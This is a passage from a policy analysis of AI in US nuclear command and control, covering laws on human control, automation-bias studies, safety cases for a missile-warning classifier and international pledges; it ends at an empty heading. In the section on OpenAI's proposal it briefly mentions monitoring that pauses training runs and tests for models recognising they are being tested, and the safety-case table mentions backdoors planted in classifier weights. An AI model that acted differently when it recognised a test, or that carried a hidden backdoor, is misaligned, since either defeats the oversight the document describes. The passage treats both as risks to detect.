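Congress has put less into law than some supporters claim. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the policy statement in the defence act for 2025. The statement protects positive human actions only "in execution of decisions by the President", so it is narrower than the posture review. It doesn't define a positive human action or set a penalty or deadline. It also supports the use of AI in early-warning networks. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the provision keeps final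 authorization firmly under human control. But a launch would satisfy the text even if the president had followed a program's advice, as long as a crew then turned its keys.

The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes the next defence act, which became law in December 2025. LawAI, a legal research group, highlights five AI provisions in that act, including a steering committee and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. None of the five is a rule about nuclear decisions.

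Bills that Congress hasn't passed use stronger language. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft defence act for 2027 that includes an outright ban on AI decisions to launch. Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* summarises a separate bill, S. 4113, that would stop the Pentagon from using AI to carry out a launch.

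| Instrument | Operative words | Covers AI that informs the President? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" his decisions | Yes | Policy that a president can replace |
| Defence act for 2025, section 1638 | AI "should not compromise" positive human actions "in execution of" his decisions | No | Law, as a statement of policy |
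| Senate committee draft for 2027 | No AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | No | Not law by mid-November 2026 |
| S. 4113 | No AI "to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | No | Proposed |

The Senate draft comes closest to describing what human control requires. Operators of the military systems it covers would need adequate monitoring data and the ability to supervise the systems, intervene, and take manual control. The draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses. But it relies on "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons that, as Liang points out, has never had a clear definition. It would have the Pentagon's test office check these systems in the same year that the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. It also omits the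 ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026).

The House passed a shorter version in July 2026. According to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense*, Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill that month to protest the war with Iran. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still listed the legislation as unfinished in mid-November. The delay matters more because in January the Pentagon's leadership ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. A supplier under such a contract couldn't forbid nuclear uses, so the limits would have to come from the law and government policy.

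Britain says it will keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI it uses in its strategic systems. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States committed to keeping human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. Both commitments leave the same terms undefined.

The meaning of "informing" is already a practical question. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission because they help analyse and interpret large streams of data. The commander was talking about building an "AI-first" workforce, so much of this use may be office work. If any of it contributes to a warning or a briefing,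 the posture review's promise applies, but nobody has explained publicly what the human has to do.

### The officer's failure rate

Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm on a fraction *f* of harmless alerts, and the officer who reviews its alarms catches a fraction *c* of the false ones. The fraction of harmless alerts that get past both is

*f* × (1 − *c*)

In an invented example, *f* is one in 10,000 and the officer catches 90% of false alarms, so one false alarm passes per 100,000 alerts. If haste and a persuasive display cut the catch rate to 30%, seven pass per 100,000, even though the software is just as accurate. At ten alerts a day, a false alarm would pass about once every 27 years in the first case and once every four years in the second.

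An officer can also reject a real attack. If the system detects 99% of attacks and the officer wrongly dismisses 5% of those reports, overall detection falls to about 94%. An officer who rejected every alarm would catch every false one but never warn of a real attack, so a certifier needs to know both how often the officer accepts false alarms and how often the officer rejects real ones.

These figures hold only if the officer has something to check the system against. Suppose the classifier gives a sunlit cloud and a real missile the same score of 0.97, and the officer sees only the score. An officer who rejects 90% of the clouds with that score will also reject 90% of the missiles with it. To do better, the officer needs information that the score doesn't contain, such as the radar track or, as in 1960, the news that the Soviet leader is in New York. An explanation written by the AI doesn't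 solve the problem, because a system that has mistaken a cloud for a missile may also describe it as one.

A second officer at the same screen adds little for the same reason. If each officer independently caught 90% of false alarms, adding the second would cut the number that get through from ten per million alerts to one. If the same display misled the second officer in nine of those ten cases, nine would still get through.

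### Deferring to the machine, or ignoring it

*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to a machine when other evidence should make a person doubt it. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. In missile warning, automation bias leads officers to accept false alarms, and algorithm aversion could lead them to dismiss a real attack.

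Automation bias can also lead officers to miss an attack if they stop checking for themselves. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft. The instruments were always right, and half the students also had an automated aid that was nearly always right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

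Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn looked for both tendencies in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to defer to it, and deference levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

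This was a survey of the public with nothing at stake, so the effect may be larger or smaller among trained officers. The pattern is still a warning about short courses, because staff who have learned enough to use an AI tool, but not enough to know how it fails, may be worse at catching its errors than staff who distrust it.

Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. A catch rate of 30% is therefore not an absurd assumption for people shown a wrong suggestion, although grading a mammogram differs from judging a missile track.

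Language models can have a similar effect. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all had 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary medical references. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors on three of the cases. They averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, scores on those fell by about 28 points.

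The trial was small, but the doctors worked in better conditions than advisers would have in an emergency conference. They had more than 12 minutes per case, other sources to consult and recent training in criticising a model's output. An adviser with five minutes to read a faulty briefing would probably do worse.

Experiments on decisions to kill are rarer, and most use civilian participants. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to tell enemies from civilians in a simulated drone mission while a robot advised them. The robot disagreed with them at random, yet in most of those cases they reversed their decision.

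Military operations provide some evidence from trained crews. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. The designers relied on automation because crews facing a heavy missile attack would have had no time for long checks. A nuclear warning centre faces a similar conflict between speed and checking. Agahi cites the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as a more recent example of the danger of acting on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. A single strike can't show how often reviewers miss such errors, or separate the effect of AI from that of bad intelligence.

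None of these studies tested missile-warning officers, and there seems to be no public figure for how often they catch a false alarm, so the catch rate in the worked example could be too high or too low.

### Making human control operational

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states need to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Several proposals would do this, and researchers have tested parts of most of them.

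The most basic safeguard is to give officers the raw data from each sensor, which exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. But the radiologists could see the mammograms and the students had accurate instruments, and many still followed the machine. Officers also need time to read the data and a reason to look at it.

A stronger version has somebody analyse the data without seeing the AI's answer. One officer could record a judgement of the radar and infrared tracks while another worked with the classifier, and the assessing commander would then see whether they agreed. A simpler version asks the same officer to commit to a judgement before the score appears. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs of this kind on 199 people in 2021. People followed wrong AI advice less often than when the AI only explained its advice, but they disliked the designs that helped them most.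 Officers might dislike them too, so commanders would have to make the step mandatory.

A second person using the same aid cannot be relied on to catch its errors. When Skitka, Mosier and colleagues repeated their flight experiment with two-person crews, the crews made about as many errors as individuals. The two-person rule protects weapons well against a disloyal individual, because defeating it would take two disloyal people, but it protects much less against a mistake that both people believe.

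A separate analysis also requires people who still have the skill to do it. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may have contributed, but the result suggests that skill can fade within months. To stay in practice, warning officers would need regular shifts with the classifier switched off. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the retention of essential military skills. That study could cover this problem if it includes warning crews.

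A minimum decision time would address haste. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found in 2022 that people relied less on an AI's first suggestion when they had longer to think. But a fixed delay is hard to apply when missiles arrive within half an hour. The political scientist Nathan Orlando warns in the journal *Survival* that newer weapons could cut the time for a decision to three minutes, according to a summary by the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI. In that case, a ten-minute minimum would require leaders to absorb the attack before responding.

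A workable rule could set a condition instead of a time. For example, it could bar advisers from recommending a launch on the basis of AI-processed warning until a source independent of the AI had confirmed it. An attack might destroy some land-based missiles while officers waited, but that would matter less to a country that relies on submarines.

The evidence for training with planted errors is better. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but not thoroughly enough to remove the risk.

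Planting errors would also let officials measure the catch rate. If crews caught all of 29 planted false alarms, officials could claim with 95% confidence that crews catch more than 90% of errors like those, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Demonstrating a very low software failure rate takes millions of trials.

The drill must also resemble real shifts, in which errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one in a hundred did. A crew that expects an error in every drill will look harder than one that hasn't seen an error for years. If trainers planted one error per hundred alerts, they would need 2,900 alerts to collect 29 results. They should also use a separate copy of the system, because simulated attack data in the live system caused the false alarm of 1979.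 Officers would then know they were in a simulator, so the measured catch rate would probably be somewhat too high.

Officers who have the right to disregard the system might still not use it if they expect punishment for being wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in another experiment that students made fewer automation errors when they had to account for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. Commanders could apply this by reviewing the quality of an officer's reasons, whether the officer accepted or rejected the alarm. The officer also needs something to use in place of a rejected result, which is another reason to keep the older displays and rules running.

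The same measures apply differently to the other two components. For the targeting planner, an officer could work out a few routes by hand and compare them with the planner's, and there is usually time for this before a crisis. For the briefing tool, an analyst would read the original reports and list the most important facts before seeing the summary. That could take longer than writing the briefing without AI, so staff would be tempted to skip it in an emergency.

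### The case that AI would make people safer

People make mistakes even without AI. They get tired, misread displays and load exercise data into live systems. According to Agahi, the benefits of AI in warning depend on it supporting human judgement rather than replacing it. On this view, a person with AI should be compared with the same person without it.

Medicine provides a strong example in favour. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and to mark suspicious areas. In the final results, published in 2026, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening. The rate of false positives did not increase, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. So automation bias doesn't have to cancel out the benefit of a good system.

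But the Swedish researchers could follow the women for two years and count the cancers that each method had missed. A warning centre can't do this for nuclear attacks. It could run a similar trial on false alarms, with some crews using the classifier and others not. Requiring such a trial before introducing a classifier would be reasonable.

Results in other fields are less favourable. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. ChinaTalk raises the question of what to do when AI outperforms humans in a job where governments have insisted on a human in the loop. A trial could show which is better at handling peacetime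 false alarms. Nobody knows which is better in a real attack, so there is no good basis there for removing the human or for assuming that the human improves the result.

In the worked example, if a new classifier caused an officer's catch rate to fall from 90% to 30%, the classifier would need to cut false alarms from one in 10,000 to one in 70,000 to keep the rate of uncaught false alarms unchanged. Demonstrating this on live alerts would take about 210,000 alerts without a false alarm, or 57 years at ten a day. It would be much easier to keep the catch rate at 90% and test it with planted errors.

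Some strategists would go further and automate retaliation, so that an enemy could not escape it by destroying the leadership. Orlando opposes letting AI decide on a launch, and values human doubt, fear and caution because they have stopped people from acting on false alarms. But according to RTVI, he also thinks attackers would be less likely to strike if they suspected that retaliation was automatic. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz found some support for this in 2025, when they gave British members of parliament and members of the public a scenario about a Russian invasion of Estonia. The respondents found automated nuclear threats more credible than other nuclear threats. But this gain in credibility would come from removing the person who might stop a false alarm. The human catch rate would fall to zero, so in the worked example, all ten false alarms per 100,000 alerts would pass.

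The argument that software could save time is more promising. In 2025, the US Air Force held trials in which crews and commercial software planned responses to conventional battle problems. After one trial, the Air Force reported that the best software worked up to 90% faster than the crews, and that 97% of its options were viable, compared with 48% of theirs. These are the Air Force's own figures, and the tasks did not involve nuclear warning. But if software could correlate sensor data in one minute instead of four, officials would have three more minutes before a missile landed.

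The saved minutes help only if people use them to check the warning. Kimball fears that faster processing will speed up operations and weaken human oversight of the main decisions and the plans behind them. Staff could easily use the time to prepare more options or give a longer briefing. Commanders could prevent this by reserving the time for the officer who examines the raw data, and could record during exercises whether that officer gets it.

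## Building the safety case and having it reviewed

Recorded alerts, signed weights, formal proofs and planted errors each support a different claim about the missile-warning classifier. Someone must combine this evidence and decide whether it justifies using the classifier, which engineers in many hazardous industries do with a safety case. The argument in a safety case covers a system only "for a given application in a given operating environment" (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*). A good safety case for using the classifier in peacetime therefore does not justify using it in a war.

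### Claims, arguments and defeaters

A safety case begins with one broad claim. Engineers divide it into narrower claims until a test, proof or inspection can support each one directly. At every division, they have to explain why the broader claim would be true if all the narrower ones were. Reviewers can then question the evidence, or accept it and question what the engineers conclude from it. Safety cases can be long. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes a 317-part case for a car's adaptive cruise control and a 506-part case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider.

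A *defeater* is a fact that would break a step in the argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim it can fly safely in the current wind. Unexpected turbulence higher up would defeat that claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates *rebutting* defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from *undercutting* defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. If the classifier missed a recorded missile, that would rebut a claim that it misses none, and the developer would have to repair the classifier. If the developer had trained it on the test recordings, that would undercut the claim. The classifier might still be accurate, but the developer would have to run new tests.

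Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers record defeaters inconsistently, which makes audits easier to game. They want each record to show who raised the objection, which version of the system it concerned, why the engineers accepted or dismissed it, what risk remains, and what would reopen the question. The version matters a great deal for a classifier that gets new weights several times a year, because an answer that was right for the old weights may be wrong after an update.

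### The AMLAS method

AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, is a published method for building a safety case for a learned component. It has six stages:

1. Engineers decide what the whole system needs from the component. For example, a car might have to identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away.
2. They turn this into requirements that they can measure, such as locating a person to within five pixels.
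3. They collect data that is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Verifiers keep one set of data that the developers never see.
4. Developers train the model and record why they made each choice.
5. Verifiers test the model or prove properties of it. The more critical the model is, the more independent of the developers they should be.
6. Engineers install the model and monitor whether their assumptions still hold. If they assumed daylight, the car has to measure the light and return control to the driver when it gets dark.

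Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) counts 34 items of evidence across the stages and gives a complete safety case for a learned component that detects pedestrians for an emergency brake. The brake is a demonstrator that runs in a simulator under a narrow range of conditions, so the case shows that engineers can follow the method, but not that the method works for a system in service.

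AMLAS suits the missile-warning classifier better than the briefing tool because it is mainly for models trained on labelled examples before they are used. It also relies on regulators or experts in the field to set the acceptable level of risk. A developer without an official limit on false nuclear warnings could complete all six stages without knowing whether the result was good enough.

### OpenAI's proposal

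AI companies have begun to borrow the idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In such a run, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

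The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the proposed measures, including tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, live monitoring that can pause a run automatically, and thresholds that block a run if the model too often recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development or release.

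A military buyer could use some of this evidence, especially the records and the tests of whether a model recognises that it is being tested. But the September guidelines cover only training, and a safety case for a training run doesn't show that a briefing tool's output includes every vital fact. The reviewers are OpenAI's own advisory group, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. The buyer would need a separate safety case for the briefing tool, and reviewers who don't answer to the supplier.

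### A fragment for the missile-warning classifier

With invented figures, the top claim for the classifier might be:

*No more than one false attack report in 25 years gets past the officer who checks the classifier's reports, and at least 94% of real attacks get through.*

The operating conditions would specify the radars and satellites, the exact version of the weights, a rate of about ten alerts a day, and a trained officer who can see each sensor's data. They would also include war, with jamming, decoys and damaged sensors. The classifier's main purpose is to detect the start of a war, so a developer should not leave war out to make the case easier.

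| Sub-claim | Evidence it would need | Defeater to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: it raises a false alarm on fewer than one in 10,000 harmless alerts and detects at least 99% of attacks | 30,000 harmless alerts without a false alarm, and 300 attacks without a miss | The simulated attacks differ from real ones |
| Independence: no single fault both causes a false alarm and corrupts the data the officer checks | A map of every data path, and tests with faulty clocks, bad messages and exercise data | Exercise data enters before the paths divide, so the classifier and the displays show the same false attack |
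| Tamper resistance: the weights in use are the ones that passed the tests, and nobody planted a fault in them | Signed weights, controlled training data, a repeat of the training, and scans for backdoors | A backdoor that no practical test can find |
| Human check: officers catch at least 90% of false alarms and dismiss no more than 5% of real attacks | 29 planted false alarms, all caught, and 59 planted attacks, none dismissed | Officers do worse in a crisis than in a drill |

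The argument from these sub-claims to the top claim is partly arithmetic. Multiplying the classifier's rates by the officers' gives the same results as the earlier example of the human check. Together, the classifier and officer pass on about one false alarm every 27 years and detect about 94% of real attacks. The sub-claims on independence and tampering justify the multiplication. If one fault could mislead both the classifier and the officer, or if someone had swapped the weights after the tests, the calculated results would no longer describe the system in use.

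The accuracy sub-claim fails first. An archive could supply the harmless alerts, but the 300 attacks would have to come from a simulator that nobody can check against a nuclear war. The lack of such a check undercuts the 99% figure without showing that it is wrong.

Better evidence for the other three sub-claims can't make up for this. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in each of those three and 50% confident in the one about accuracy. If their doubts never overlap, their confidence that all four are true is 1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.5), or 35%. If the doubts overlap as much as possible, it is 50%. Removing every doubt about the other three would still leave their confidence in all four at 50%.

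Safety engineers disagree about how seriously to take such numbers. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), critics found that some methods for calculating confidence give implausible results. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby reply that their method, Assurance 2.0, is conservative and applies numbers only after reviewers have judged the argument sound. But they too attach little meaning to the absolute values and would use them only for comparison. The 35% is therefore a poor estimate of the probability that the top claim is true, but it shows that more work on tamper resistance would be the wrong priority.

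The developer could instead make a smaller claim. AMLAS allows engineers to use an existing system as the standard of comparison. If the older warning software kept running, and either it or the classifier could send an attack report to the officer, the classifier couldn't block a report that the older software would have sent. The developer could then claim that adding the classifier causes no additional missed attacks, without proving the 99%. The developer could measure the extra false alarms in peacetime. A reviewer should still ask whether officers would dismiss the older software's alarm because the classifier was silent. Trainers could test this with simulated attacks on which the two disagree.

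### Why a surety case asks for more

A case about safety alone could ignore missed attacks. If the only danger were an inadvertent launch, the developer could make the case very strong by raising the classifier's threshold until it hardly ever reported an attack. A surety case must also show that the classifier doesn't make the weapons less effective, so it has to address missed attacks, which could destroy the weapons before anyone used them.

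Tampering is a surety failure even if the classifier's output stays right, whereas it matters for safety only if it could make the output wrong. If a spy copied the weights, the classifier would be just as accurate and all the test results would still apply. But the spy's government could study the weights and design decoys to fool the classifier, so the surety case would need new evidence even though nobody had changed the system.

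The safety and surety cases can also conflict. Suppose the classifier shuts down whenever its weights fail a signature check. This protects officers from false reports by a corrupted classifier, but gives an intruder an easy way to shut it down just before an attack. The rule might be acceptable in a safety case, but a surety case would also have to show that the older software could take over.

### What the civil regulators concluded

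Civil nuclear operators already have to show regulators that they control their risks. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, considers how AI would affect this. The regulators concluded that standards for AI in nuclear facilities don't yet provide enough assurance where a failure would have serious consequences, and thought agreed standards were unlikely in the near future. The paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance.

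The regulators also wrote that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. This is right about attacks but goes slightly too far for peacetime false alarms, which testers can count. The regulators propose getting reliability from the surrounding system, using simple conventional equipment to limit what the AI can do and independent layers of protection in case it fails.

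They sort AI uses by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does on its own. They then divide the serious uses by whether people can check the output in a reasonable time before acting on it. An officer checks the classifier's output but may have only a few minutes to do so, so the classifier arguably belongs in the second group, where people can't check in time. The targeting planner belongs in the first group if staff use it well before a crisis. The briefing tool would move from the first group to the second when an attack warning began, even if nobody changed its software.

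Later work has not closed the gap. Adelard's March 2026 report for the British regulator, which gives a contractor's view rather than official policy, still calls for research on basic problems of AI assurance. It mostly assumes that a model stops learning before deployment, because showing that every later change would be safe is probably infeasible. The new international documents it lists, such as a specification for AI in road vehicles, don't deal with nuclear warning.

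Several civil lessons also apply to nuclear command. One is to use the simplest technology that will do the job, which might mean no AI. Another is to do a *gap analysis*, in which an operator goes through the existing standards, finds the parts that don't work for AI and proposes another protection for each. The Air Force could do this with its software manual. Statement coverage would be one gap, and limits on the classifier's output might partly fill it.

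Other lessons carry over badly. Engineers at civil reactors can often make an AI failure harmless by having conventional equipment shut the reactor down, but a warning centre can't safely stop giving warnings. Except in cases of sabotage, reactors also don't face an enemy who chooses the moment when the software is most likely to fail. And a civil regulator can refuse permission to an operator because it is independent of that operator, whereas military programmes often regulate themselves. Britain's civil regulator licenses the sites where the country builds its warheads, but the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which oversees the wider military programme, is part of the Ministry of Defence.

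### Who could review the case

The Pentagon's test office could check the classifier's accuracy, and the Air Force's safety specialists could check how its output reaches other systems. The weapons laboratories have people who understand both machine learning and nuclear secrets. None of these groups could easily judge the whole safety case alone, and all are part of the government that wants the system.

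A *fail-safe review* is broader. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic review of nuclear and related systems, meant to make them as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led one for the United States in the early 1990s. In the following years, the Navy fitted its missile submarines with coded devices that stopped crews from launching without outside information, which suggests such reviews can lead to changes in equipment.

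In the defence act for 2022, Congress ordered another review, to cover the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, command and control, and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it. Its scope clearly includes warning software, which the Pentagon's surety standards may not cover. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review confirmed that the Pentagon had commissioned the work. It is unclear how closely the reviewers looked at machine-learned components, and Congress gave the order in December 2021, before language models were in wide use. Any public account of the results would have to leave out specific weaknesses, since an enemy could exploit them.

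In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct a new generation of reviews that take account of AI. Isabelle Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions on which past reviews may have relied: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. All three are doubtful for the missile-warning classifier, so a review that relied on them could approve it for the wrong reasons.

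### Published risk frameworks

Reviewers would also need criteria. Writing for the European Leadership Network, a security research group, Saltini examined the risks of different kinds of AI and laid the basis for a general framework for nuclear command and control.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes that five defence and energy bodies, including US Strategic Command and the agency that maintains the warheads, jointly write an official American framework. The framework would cover false statements by generative AI, excessive trust by operators, and attacks on the software. The memo recommends testing operators when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, and watching how they respond to simulated attacks on the AI. These tests would give much better evidence of whether the human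 check works than a drill under calm conditions.

But the memo concentrates on the faults of generative AI and is less useful for assessing a classifier that meets an unfamiliar attack. It also proposes that Strategic Command help apply the framework. The command knows how officers would use the system, but because it also wants the system, someone else should have the power to reject it.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental nuclear launch, because promises of human oversight are not enough. The National Institute for Deterrence Studies' podcast episode *AI in NC3* discusses what is probably the same article and compares its approach with risk assessment in civil nuclear power.

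A limit would supply the risk target that AMLAS requires, but it would be hard to check. In the fragment, a false report gets past the officer about every 27 years. If a president would order a launch after one such report in 100, which is purely a guess, an accidental launch would happen about once in 2,700 years. To meet a limit of one in a million per year, no more than one false report could get past the officer every 10,000 years. To show that with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30,000 years without one. The limit would still be useful, because officials would have to state how much risk they accept and how much of the protection they expect from the president's judgement.

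### Secrecy, independence and confirmation bias

Assurance depends on evidence that other people can examine. When that evidence is secret, the reviewers need clearance and independence more than they need to be members of the public. In 1990, a House committee's panel of three scientists with access to classified material warned of gaps in warhead safety data. A similar panel could read the classifier's full safety case, while the government published the structure of the argument, without sensor details or thresholds, so that outside researchers could look for missing steps. Secrecy would still have a drawback, because those researchers couldn't attack the real weights, and outsiders have discovered many of the known ways to fool neural networks.

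Cleared reviewers often come from the same laboratories, companies and commands as the people they review. They may share those people's assumptions or hope for future contracts. Excluding them all would be a mistake, because few other people understand nuclear operations. One member of the 1990 panel, John Foster, had directed a weapons laboratory, and the panel still criticised the weapons. Reporting to Congress rather than to the Pentagon probably helped it do so. A panel for the classifier could include machine-learning researchers from outside the nuclear programme, report to Congress, and adopt the Air Force's three-year bar on verifiers moving to the developer's team.

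Another criticism is of safety cases themselves. Nancy Leveson has argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages them to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was already safe and had missed the danger that destroyed it. An independent adviser had been involved in preparing the case but didn't prevent this.

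*Assurance 2.0* (2020) acknowledges that confirmation bias is a concern. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but they usually arrive near the end, when changes are expensive. The method therefore requires engineers to search for defeaters throughout development and record the results. It also includes a *countercase*, a full argument that the top claim is false. For the missile-warning classifier, a separate team with access to the data and simulator could start a countercase before training begins and try to show that the classifier will miss an attack. This would give at least some people a professional reason to look for faults. The exercise would work only if officials were prepared to delay or cancel the classifier when the team succeeded.

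Language models could help to find objections. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* examines 171 AI-generated objections to the cruise-control and collider cases. One is that nobody had analysed the inner workings of the car's radar and machine-learning system, so engineers might not be able to predict its failures. That objection applies equally to the missile-warning classifier. It is also fairly obvious, and a long list of obvious objections could make an important one easy to miss, so experts would still have to judge which matter.

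## Checking another state's promise of human control

A cleared panel in Washington could read the missile-warning classifier's full safety case. Russian and Chinese officials will never see it, even though a false American warning could kill their citizens too. They have only public promises and whatever their intelligence services learn. American officials are in the same position with Russian and Chinese systems.

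### What states have promised

The United States pledged in 2022 to keep a human in the loop, and Britain and France followed. American diplomats then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China. On 16 November 2024, the two countries affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, then a White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call this an agreement. Each government put the same sentence in its own account of a meeting, and he still counts that as a win by the standards of US-China arms control.

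Unlike the American, British and French pledges, the sentence covers only the decision. None of these pledges bans AI from command and control. Chris McGuire, another former official, told ChinaTalk that people who describe the policy as a ban are badly mistaken, and that AI will be a great help in early warning. An inspector who found a machine-learning component in a warning centre would therefore not have found a violation.

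The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and, where security allows, to tell other countries how they carry them out. The resolution isn't legally binding.

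The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that every nuclear weapon state opposed it or abstained.

| State | Public position on human control | Vote on the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Covers informing and executing the President's decisions (2022), and the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, with China) | Against |
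| Britain and France | Covers all actions critical to informing and executing their decisions | Against |
| China | Covers the decision to use nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| Russia, Israel, North Korea | The resolution quotes no pledge from them | Against |
| India | Humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons (October 2026) | Presumably abstained |
| Pakistan | The resolution quotes no pledge from it | Presumably abstained |

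Three governments that promise human control thus voted against a demand for it. Their reasons are not entirely clear. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an American complaint about "a global governance regime", but that complaint was about a separate resolution on military AI in general. *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, from the Russian news site Pravda.Ru, reports without naming a source that the nuclear states objected to vague wording that might restrict military development. The objection would make sense, since "control and oversight" of a whole communications system could mean many things.

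The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. In that year's disarmament debate, India said that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). At a meeting in December, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons also called for human control, but all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

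### The talks of 2026

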